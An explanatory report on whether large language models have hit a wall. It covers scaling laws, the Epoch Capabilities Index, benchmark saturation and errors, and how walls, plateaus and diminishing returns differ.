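# Whether language models have hit a wall, and what public doubt about AI progress shows

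## How language models are built, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers call the most capable models at any given time frontier models, and since 2022 scientists, investors and journalists have argued over whether these are nearing a limit they cannot pass. Some hold that the limits come from the method itself and will last. Others reply that every slowdown so far has ended once developers added resources or found a new technique. The two sides are often talking about different stages of development, either the first round of training or everything developers do afterwards.

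### From text to a trained model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, contains a riddle that can serve as an example at every stage. What is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned? The answer is a coffee bean.

Before a model processes the riddle, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of simple calculating units. Nearly all leading models arrange the layers in a design called the transformer, whose distinctive feature is a mechanism called attention. In each layer, attention calculates how much each earlier token should contribute to the processing of the current one, so "dark",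 "ground" and "drowned" can all affect what comes after the closing question. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

The model's output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. A large model has many billions of them. They start out random, and so do the model's predictions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens, much of it text from the internet, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that follows. They measure the error as a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a web page in the training data contains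 the riddle with its solution, and the model has reached the word "coffee". If it gives "bean" a probability of 10 percent, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. At 50 percent the loss is 0.69, and at 100 percent it is zero. An algorithm then works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts them all in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of text. The average loss never reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next, but it falls in a regular way as models, data and computation grow. Researchers call the formulas fitted to this trend scaling laws.

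Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly the scale of the largest runs, which Bengio and colleagues think had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. A run of this size occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

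Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the riddle, it may supply the answer or a second riddle, because riddles on web pages often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further. They can show it worked examples of good answers, and they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. In one version, the scores come from human preferences. In another, a program compares the last line of each attempt with "coffee bean" and rewards the matches. The second version suits mathematics and computer code, where a program can check an answer easily. It is much harder to apply to a business plan or a scientific hypothesis, and this difference recurs in the arguments about limits.

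### What happens when someone uses the model

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but the amount of computation it uses to answer, called inference-time compute, can vary. A model that replies immediately makes only one pass through its layers for each token of the reply. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one.

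Bengio and colleagues give examples, adapted from real responses, of both kinds of model answering the riddle. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and justifies this by claiming that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares each with the clues, and chooses the coffee bean. One riddle is weak evidence, but measurements also suggest that reasoning improves answers. When researchers gave an experimental model named s1 more computation per answer, its results on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions improved substantially. Longer chains of thought do not always help, and some wander or repeat themselves.

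To build an agent, developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a program that runs code, and add software that feeds the result of each action back to the model. Suppose the job is now to collect fifty riddles, check that each has only one sensible answer, and publish them on a web page. The agent has to make a plan, search, run checks and correct its mistakes over hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the job. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected up to December 2025, even a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task.

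To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The riddle could be one item among several hundred. If the riddle and its solution also appeared in the training text, a correct answer may show only memory. Items can also be faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on the field, cites a review in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2 percent on one mathematics test to 42 percent on another. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly everything on it, so it no longer tells them apart. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, scores rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. A flat line at the top of such a chart means that the test can't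 measure further improvement, but it can be mistaken for a sign that the models have stopped improving.

### Several routes to better models

For most of the past decade, developers improved models mainly by making pretraining larger. Then reinforcement learning and longer reasoning began to contribute more of the gains, and agents with tools came next. Bengio and colleagues find that larger pretraining runs still improve models, though a growing share of the improvement comes from other methods.

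OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved on its predecessors about as much as the scaling laws implied, but OpenAI discontinued it. GPT-5 beats it on a range of benchmarks, though outside estimates suggest that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation. Anyone who judged progress by the returns on ever larger pretraining had reason to be disappointed by GPT-4.5, even though the best available score kept rising.

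Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an essay written in late 2024 after reports of disappointing results inside the laboratories, drew the distinction early. It concluded that the returns to larger pretraining seemed to be levelling off, a much narrower claim than that the whole approach had stopped working. OpenAI had just released o1, its first reasoning model, and the essay treated it as a possible second route to progress. It also cited Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said that in his work on poker, letting a program calculate for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear score, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to open-ended work, but it does show that computation at the time of use can sometimes replace an enormous amount of training.

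It is less clear how independent the routes are, because a reasoning model builds on a pretrained one. A better base model may need fewer steps to reach an answer, but if it is also larger, each step costs more, and Obsolete left open which effect would be greater. If pretraining stopped yielding gains, the later routes might keep producing them for years, or might soon stall without better base models to build on. People can agree on every published score and still disagree about which would happen.

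### The positions

The best-known advocate of the view that language models have lasting limits is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to build a different kind of system at his own company, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun accepts that predicting the next token works for code and mathematics, because these consist of fairly predictable sequences. But he argues that most of what happens in the physical world is far less predictable, in remarks relayed by IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He points out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He also compares the data available to models and children, as reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Nearly all public text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has taken in roughly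 the same amount through the eyes, at about two megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours. If he is right, more text and longer reasoning will keep producing models that are better at mathematics and programming without closing the gap to a mind that can handle the physical world. That would take a system that learns how the world behaves and predicts the effects of its own actions. The data comparison is weaker than the argument about predictability, which does not depend on it. The comparison counts bytes, and a frame of video holds less meaning than a paragraph of text, as Bengio and colleagues note. It also applies to models trained on text alone, whereas many current ones process images and sound.

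People who expect language models to keep improving can accept that no single method will scale forever, as long as they believe developers will keep finding more of the old inputs or a new technique before progress stops. The record so far supports them. The relation between scale and performance has held as models grew a millionfold. Larger models were only a little better at adding large numbers until people prompted them to work step by step, when they improved abruptly, so the apparent lack of ability was partly due to poor prompting. Where a program can check answers, models can also generate their own training material, which eases the shortage of human text. Even The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), a column about what language leaves out, concedes that these models turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". But scaling laws are observed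 regularities with no proof behind them, and developers' past success in overcoming limits does not guarantee that they will overcome the next one.

A third view, between these two, is that progress continues but is becoming more expensive, more uneven, or both. On cost, Obsolete points to the chart that OpenAI published with o1. Performance rises in a roughly straight line, but the computation axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain takes a multiple of the computation that the last one took. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation for one frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. On unevenness, R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best model scored 93 percent on graduate-level science questions, above the 81.2 percent of human experts, while the best model on a clock-reading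 test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people. In February 2026 a tester asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 of them recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Each model had only one try, and developers may well have fixed that particular failure since. The broader pattern of uneven ability is harder to dismiss, because nobody had predicted that this question would be difficult.

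In practice, the middle view can lead to the same outcome as either of the others. If costs rise fast enough, investors stop paying and progress effectively ends, even though further advances remain possible. If techniques become more efficient as fast as costs rise, nobody outside the laboratories notices the difficulty. In scenarios that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the OECD considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will have stalled, slowed, continued or sped up. Its precedent for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose for thirty years and then levelled off. Its precedent for a speed-up is DNA sequencing, where new methods kept replacing those that had reached their limits.

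### What the limits are, and what doubt can show

The questions so far are what limits the models, how firm those limits are, and what it would cost to remove them. Experiments, costs and test results bear directly on these questions. A separate question is whether a forecaster can learn anything from public doubt about AI progress that the measurements don't show. A forecaster might, if the doubters have seen models fail in their own work in ways that no benchmark records, but would learn very little if they would be just as doubtful whatever the models could do.

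News coverage of expert opinion makes this hard for the public to judge. In November 2026 Stanford's AI100 project, which convenes a panel of experts every five years, published its third report. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered it under the headline that scaling is "running out of road". The panel did find that the strategy of using ever more data and computation is meeting constraints. But in the list of findings given by Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel adds in the same point that the frontier is moving towards reasoning and inference-time compute, and in the last point it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented. Someone who read only the headline could mistake a finding about scaling for a finding about every route to progress.

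People also doubt different things about AI. Constantin quotes the panel's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way", which is a doubt about money. In survey figures reported by The Decoder, 73 percent of American experts but only 23 percent of the public take a positive view of AI's effect on the job market. A person could be among the other 77 percent because they expect the models to become very good. Only doubt about what AI can do, or how soon it will do it, contradicts a forecast of rapid progress, and general questions about trust or enthusiasm do not measure that doubt.

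## What counts as a wall, a plateau or diminishing returns

The phrase "running out of road", from the headline about the AI100 report, could mean that language models cannot get any better, that they have stopped getting better for now, or that each improvement takes more resources than the one before. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A wall is a level on a stated measure that a stated method cannot pass at any affordable cost. A plateau is a period in which the best score on a stated measure rises much more slowly than before, whatever the cause. Returns diminish when each gain of the same size costs more than the last. Anyone with a chart of scores and dates can look for a plateau. Diminishing returns are harder to establish because developers publish few cost figures. Nobody can observe a wall directly, so people infer one when developers keep spending more on a method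 but the score stops improving.

### Why one does not imply another

Suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points to a model's score. Returns diminish steeply, since the first 10 points take 10 times the original computation, the next 10 take 100 times and the next 10 take 1,000 times. But there is no wall, because the score has no upper limit. If developers can afford ten times as much computation every two years, the score rises by 5 points a year, and this can go on for decades. If investors lose patience and budgets stay flat for two years, the score hits a plateau that lasts until budgets grow again.

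If each tenfold increase instead adds only half as many points as the last (10, then 5, then 2.5), the gains never add up to more than 20, so the method has a wall 20 points above its starting level. After one step, this case looks identical to the one where every step adds 10 points. After two, they differ by 5 points, which is within the error of many measurements. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the gains per tenfold increase, rather than per year, over several steps. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so only a few companies can afford to produce the decisive evidence.

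A method can also have a wall without causing a plateau, if developers move to another method before they reach it. A claim about a wall should also name the measure. Pretraining loss has an undisputed wall, because it can never reach zero, but we can infer little from that limit about how well a model could do mathematics. The claim should also state what budget counts as "affordable". A level that takes a $100 billion training run is a wall for a company with $10 billion to spend, until chips or algorithms become ten times more efficient.

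### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so no single test can measure progress for long. It therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI says the index links benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. If a model scores 90 percent on one test and 20 percent on another, the second test is harder, and a newer model that took only the harder test can still be placed on the same scale.

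The calculation gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It assumes that a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

An algorithm then looks for the values that best fit all the observed scores at once. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score 12 percent, one at 140 should score 50 percent, and one at 150 should score 88 percent. Going from 150 to 160 adds only 10 percentage points, and going from 160 to 170 adds less than 2. This is saturation, where ability keeps rising by equal amounts but the score hardly moves. It happens sooner on steeper curves, as Epoch AI's charts of individual benchmarks show.

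*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the formula does not supply a unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten points are therefore half the distance between those two models. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140, and a straight line on this scale partly reflects the assumed shape of the curve.

Epoch AI also recalculates old scores whenever it adds models or benchmarks. The table compares selected leading models in two editions of Epoch AI's data, from mid-2026 and 1 September 2026.

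| Model | Release | Score, mid-2026 | Error range, mid-2026 | Score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 124.9–131.5 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 125.9–132.7 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed point | 130.0 |
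| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.7–141.2 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.1–147.9 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed point | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 | 162.5 |

Most changes are small, but they can alter which model holds the record. Claude Fable 5 fell just short of it in the mid-2026 edition and held it in September's, although the model had not changed. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates Capability Index with stronger benchmarking method*, the index now also takes each model's best result across all settings instead of scoring each setting separately. Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version's scores are not comparable with the public ones, so anyone who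 quotes a trend has to say which version it comes from. Globaia points out that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, used Anthropic's version for the benchmark trend in its report of 5 November 2026.

### The plateau of 2023 and 2024

A workable definition of a plateau is a period of at least twelve months in which the best score rises at less than half its earlier rate. Other cut-offs are possible, but without any, every slow quarter would count. The 14 months from March 2023 to May 2024 were a plateau by this definition. The best score rose from 125.8 to 128.8, or about 2.5 points a year, compared with about 7 points in the year before GPT-4. The earlier figure comes from older data that Epoch AI added for *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the error ranges for that period are very wide. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, and no later model has held it for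 as many as 100.

The plateau ended in the summer of 2024. Since the first reasoning models came out that September, the record score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's straight-line fit.

How large the change looks depends on the starting date. In Epoch AI's longer analysis, which begins in December 2021, the rate nearly doubled, from 8.3 points a year before April 2024 to 15.5 after. The earlier rate is much higher than 2.5 because it includes the steep climb up to GPT-4. A third calculation, which includes only models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gives 6 points a year. An optimist could report that progress had become five or six times faster by measuring from the plateau alone, but that would compare a good period with an unusually bad one.

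The plateau may be partly due to its starting point, because a single model that is ahead of the trend can make the following year's progress look slower than it was. On the straight line for models without reasoning, a typical leading model would score about 123 in March 2023 and 130.5 in May 2024. GPT-4 was about 3 points above this line and GPT-4o was nearly 2 below it, both within the 90 percent range.

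This index did not exist in the spring of 2024, since one of its two fixed points came out only in August 2025. Even with the first four rows of the table, an observer at the time could have concluded only that the record was rising slowly, if at all. The four scores lie within 3 points of one another, while the error range for GPT-4 alone spans 12. The same scores would have appeared if the method had reached its limit, if developers were waiting for larger computing clusters, or if they were working on a new technique that was not yet ready.

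The observer also could not have seen the acceleration coming. Epoch AI's best estimate for its start is 8 April 2024, but even with data up to December 2025, the 90 percent range runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Someone who announced a plateau in April 2024 was therefore right about the preceding year, but a wall was a claim about the future that the scores did not support. The scores also did not support certainty about a quick recovery, though someone who knew what OpenAI was working on might have had other evidence for it.

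The acceleration is fairly well supported. In Epoch AI's resampling tests, two line segments fit the data better than a single line about 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the criterion, although the analysts did not compare the two segments with smooth exponential growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a task a model can complete. These measures are not fully independent, because they all use tasks with a clear score, which reasoning models are particularly good at.

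### When the test has the ceiling

Besides saturation, the spread of question difficulty limits what a test can measure. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument with a limited range. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard can detect small differences between models near that level, but almost none between models that are much weaker or stronger. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

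FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

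The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43 Tier 4 problems. Even if 42 percent of Tier 4 had been faulty, and the early models had solved every faulty problem without getting credit, their score should have been only 47 percent, and more than half of the rise would remain. But if nobody had corrected the problems, scores might have stalled well below 100 percent, and people could easily have mistaken the stall for a limit on machine reasoning.

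Faults in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which scores had neared 100 percent, could create a false appearance of either a wall or progress. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and declared that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the whole set. They found that at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 16 percent of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A capable programmer who had never seen the problems could be expected to lose points on many of them. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which may help to explain how scores came so close to 100 percent.

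Test makers try to fix both faults. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, corrected errors in one of its answer keys and kept more of its test data secret so that developers could not train for it. Such fixes make scores more trustworthy, but they also make earlier and later scores harder to compare, because the two no longer measure quite the same thing.

### Cases that strain the definitions

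Larger pretraining seemed to stall with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 while reasoning models advanced. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, about 18 times as many as GPT-4, and it scored 137.6. The reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. The best overall score had not plateaued, and larger pretraining had not hit a wall, since GPT-4.5 was better than any earlier model without reasoning. But larger pretraining had become a less efficient way to gain points than adding reasoning.

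Five months after GPT-4.5, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which answers without a long chain of thought. It scored 140.4 with less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's estimated training computation. If models without reasoning had hit a wall at GPT-4.5's level, they got past it within half a year, through better training methods rather than larger size. It is hard to find out whether pretraining alone would have stalled later, since leading developers now combine it with other methods. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its separate trend for models without reasoning ends there.

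Scores can also hold steady while the computation needed to reach them falls. In June 2024, just after the plateau, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.4, almost the same as GPT-4 fifteen months before. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about one seventh of GPT-4's. Training computation isn't the same as the price of an answer, and a later model may have learned from the output of earlier ones. Still, progress over those months was very small when measured by the best score and large when measured by the computation needed to match GPT-4. The drop in computation is also a reason to expect higher scores later, because a developer who can match last year's model with a seventh of the computation can put the rest toward a better one.

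Scores can also rise without users noticing. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 but only about 2.5 more than o3-pro, the previous record holder. Since GPT-4, the top model has typically held the record for about seven weeks, so people who always use the newest model see many small improvements, while the difference is large to someone comparing today's model with one from two years ago. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

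A person's own requests also work like a small benchmark, which can saturate. If GPT-4 already handled nearly all the emails and recipes someone asked for, no later model could impress them much with those tasks. The plateau is real for that user and those tasks, but it doesn't show that models have stopped improving at harder ones. The index may also be rising mainly because models are getting better at tests, and finding out requires measuring their performance on real work.

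### Claims that could turn out to be false

The claim that language models have hit a wall can't be refuted in that form, because the speaker can always move the wall to the next unsolved task. A sceptic could make it testable by predicting that, before the end of 2028, no language model built by pretraining and reinforcement learning, with a training run costing up to $10 billion, will score above 180 on the ECI. Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation of runs to cost up to that much. The prediction would be bold, because Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90 percent range from 166.2 to 176.3, and would pass 180 around September 2027 if it continued at the same rate. One such model scoring above 180 would refute the prediction. If no model got there, the sceptic would still have to show that developers had tried, because a collapse in funding would produce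 the same result. A different kind of system, such as the one LeCun is building, could pass 180 without refuting the prediction, but it would refute the claim that AI as a whole was stuck.

The optimist's claim that "every slowdown has been temporary" has the same weakness, because a slowdown of any length could still end. A testable version would be that the best ECI score will rise by at least 20 points between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and by at least 7 points in every twelve-month span within that period. Seven points a year is half the recent rate, so a plateau under the rule used above would refute the claim even if progress recovered later. Both scores have to come from the same edition of the index. If the score is about 170 at the end of 2026, a score of 185 at the end of 2028 would prove both the sceptic and the optimist wrong.

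The table uses the same figures for all three ideas. A test for diminishing returns has to keep the method the same, because a better algorithm can reduce the resources needed for the next gain even when the old method was needing more for each one.

| Claim | Best ECI score up to the end of 2028 | Cost of further gains | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall at 180 for present methods, at up to $10 billion a run | Stays at or below 180 for these methods, even after developers spend close to the limit | Each tenfold increase in spending adds less than the last, and the total gain stays below a fixed limit | One model within the stated method and budget scores above 180 |
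| Plateau | Rises by less than 7 points in at least one twelve-month span, and may rise quickly before or after it | No prediction | The score rises by at least 7 points in every twelve-month span |
| Diminishing returns with a fixed method | No fixed figure: the score keeps rising if spending grows fast enough, and slows if it does not | Each further 10 points cost more than the previous 10 | Further gains of the same size cost the same or less, with the method unchanged |

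## Why each further gain costs more, and whether the inputs will last

Researchers have measured diminishing returns most carefully in pretraining, by fitting scaling laws to the losses of many models that varied in size and amount of training text. Two of these laws, from 2020 and 2022, still influence the dispute.

### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying a resource by some factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. For computation C, spent in the most efficient way, they found

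loss = (constant / C)^0.050

The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.050, five times as much computation lowers the loss by about 8 percent, and ten times as much lowers it by about 11 percent. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2²⁰ times as much computation, or about a million times. If the exponent were 0.1, the developer would need only 2¹⁰ times as much, or 1,024 times. Parameters and text had slightly larger exponents, 0.076 and 0.095, each when the other was plentiful. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by 5 percent.

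Returns therefore diminished steeply from the start, as Kaplan and colleagues said. They saw no sign of the trend leveling off, but they knew it eventually had to, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas for computation and data contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations and a trillion tokens, and they conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, give or take a factor of ten. The largest training runs have since used more than ten times the computation at the top of that range, and models have kept improving. The conjecture relied on another of their findings, since shown to be wrong, that the amount of training text should grow slowly as computation grows.

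### Chinchilla and the error that no scale removes

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size, because larger models learn more from each token. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of the same schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments, whatever the length of the run. As a result, models looked worse after a small amount of text than they would have with a schedule made for that amount.

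To test their result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60 percent. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. The gain required no extra computation, though the new balance of size and text may not explain all of it, because the two models also differed in some training details.

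Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with three parts, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the reducible error, which comes from the model's limited size and training. The exponents look much larger than Kaplan's because they apply only to the reducible error, while Kaplan's apply to the whole loss.

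Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original program had stopped searching too early, and rounding one exponent had made the fit worse. Their corrected version has a constant of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. If a developer divides the budget well, these exponents combine into a single exponent of 0.178 for computation, which is their product divided by their sum. Halving the reducible error then takes about 49 times the computation. The original exponents, fitted to largely the same experiments, give about 90 times.

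The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to larger runs. The last column converts the loss into the geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

| Computation, compared with Chinchilla | Reducible error | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.157 | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 10 times | 0.104 | 1.92 | 14.6% |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 1.89 | 15.2% |
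| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.82 | 16.2% |

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about two thirds as much as the one before, so pretraining loss has a wall at about 1.82 on this kind of text. The third and fourth rows lie far beyond the experiments behind the formula, whose largest model had about 16 billion parameters. They also leave out any improvements in the training method. In the last column, infinite computation would raise the probability only from about 14 to 16 percent, but most positions in a text have many sensible continuations, and no model could do much better there. The average can change little even when the probability changes a lot at the few positions where the next token depends on solving a problem, such as the end of the coffee riddle.

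### Whether small exponents make progress unsustainable

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, make the best-developed case that these numbers mean further scaling will fail. They accept that the trend is "formally wall-free", but they define a wall more strictly than this report does, as more data making the loss rise. They argue that a method needing 1,024 times the resources to halve its loss will run out of energy long before it reaches its goal. For comparison, standard grid methods in physics need only about 1.4 times as many grid points to halve their error.

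Critics told Succi and colleagues that the exponents in Kaplan's formula are small only because it leaves out a constant, the part of the loss that scaling can't reduce. With the constant included, the exponent is about one third for model size or data. Succi and colleagues reply that the constant makes matters worse. As models grow, it makes up a growing share of the loss, so the same increase in resources lowers the total by a smaller percentage. If the constant is only 1 percent of the starting loss, it exceeds the reducible part once resources have grown about a millionfold.

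The arithmetic is right. In the table above, the first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by less than 3 percent, far below the 11 percent that Kaplan's formula gives. But any method would show such small percentage falls as it approached the limit, even one that learned extremely fast. A model that had learned everything it could from text would do worst on this measure, because extra resources could no longer lower its loss. The percentage fall in total loss is therefore a poor guide to efficiency. Succi and colleagues also don't estimate how much energy future runs would need or what their results would be worth. Their paper shows that the resources needed to lower the loss rise steeply, but not that they will cost more than people are willing to pay.

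They also give a reason to expect the exponents to stay small. In a theory they adopt, the exponent is about 4 divided by the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Language has roughly 100 of these, so its exponent would be about 0.04. By contrast, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) predicts that the exponent for data could reach 0.5, compared with 0.28 and 0.37 in the original and corrected Chinchilla fits. If developers achieved that without changing the exponent for model size, they could halve the reducible error with about 29 times the computation instead of 49. The two theories disagree too much for a forecaster to rely on either one.

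### What a small fall in error can buy

Nobody uses a language model for its loss, so a high price for lowering it matters less if a small improvement makes the model much more useful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows how this could happen in long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the longest task it finishes half the time has

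number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps without a mistake. At 99 percent accuracy it is 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it is 693. The last improvement adds only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy per step, but the model can complete tasks ten times longer. Anyone who tested only single steps would see progress slowing even as the model became able to do much longer tasks.

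The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. An agent can do better than this predicts if it notices its mistakes, or worse if it builds on them. The argument also needs a link between pretraining loss and accuracy per step, which are different measures.

There is good evidence for part of that link. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same collection of text have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, length of training or architecture. The scaling law then determines the resources needed to reach that loss. But the relation between loss and ability varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks performance does not rise steadily as the loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier experiments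 and found that task performance followed a simple linear trend from the loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the result. So a developer can predict the next model's loss fairly well and still find the model more or less capable than expected.

Some claims of a wall avoid this problem by fitting a curve directly to test scores. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training computation. It fits an S-shaped curve anchored to two models and concludes that the gain from ten times more computation would drop from about 12 percentage points to less than one. But any score capped at 100 percent has to flatten as it nears the cap, so the chart is at most evidence that the test is saturating.

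### How much better algorithms help

The scaling laws hold the method fixed, but developers keep improving it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The drop in computation from GPT-4 to Qwen2-72B equals a halving about every five months, though that is only one pair of models.

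Halving the reducible error takes 49 times the computation if the training method stays the same, but developers could also get there by making training 49 times more efficient. That would take a little over two years if the computation needed for a given result halves every 5 months, nearly four years if it halves every 8 months, and about six and a half years if it halves every 14 months. Progress could then continue for a long time without larger budgets, as long as the efficiency gains do not themselves depend on growing budgets.

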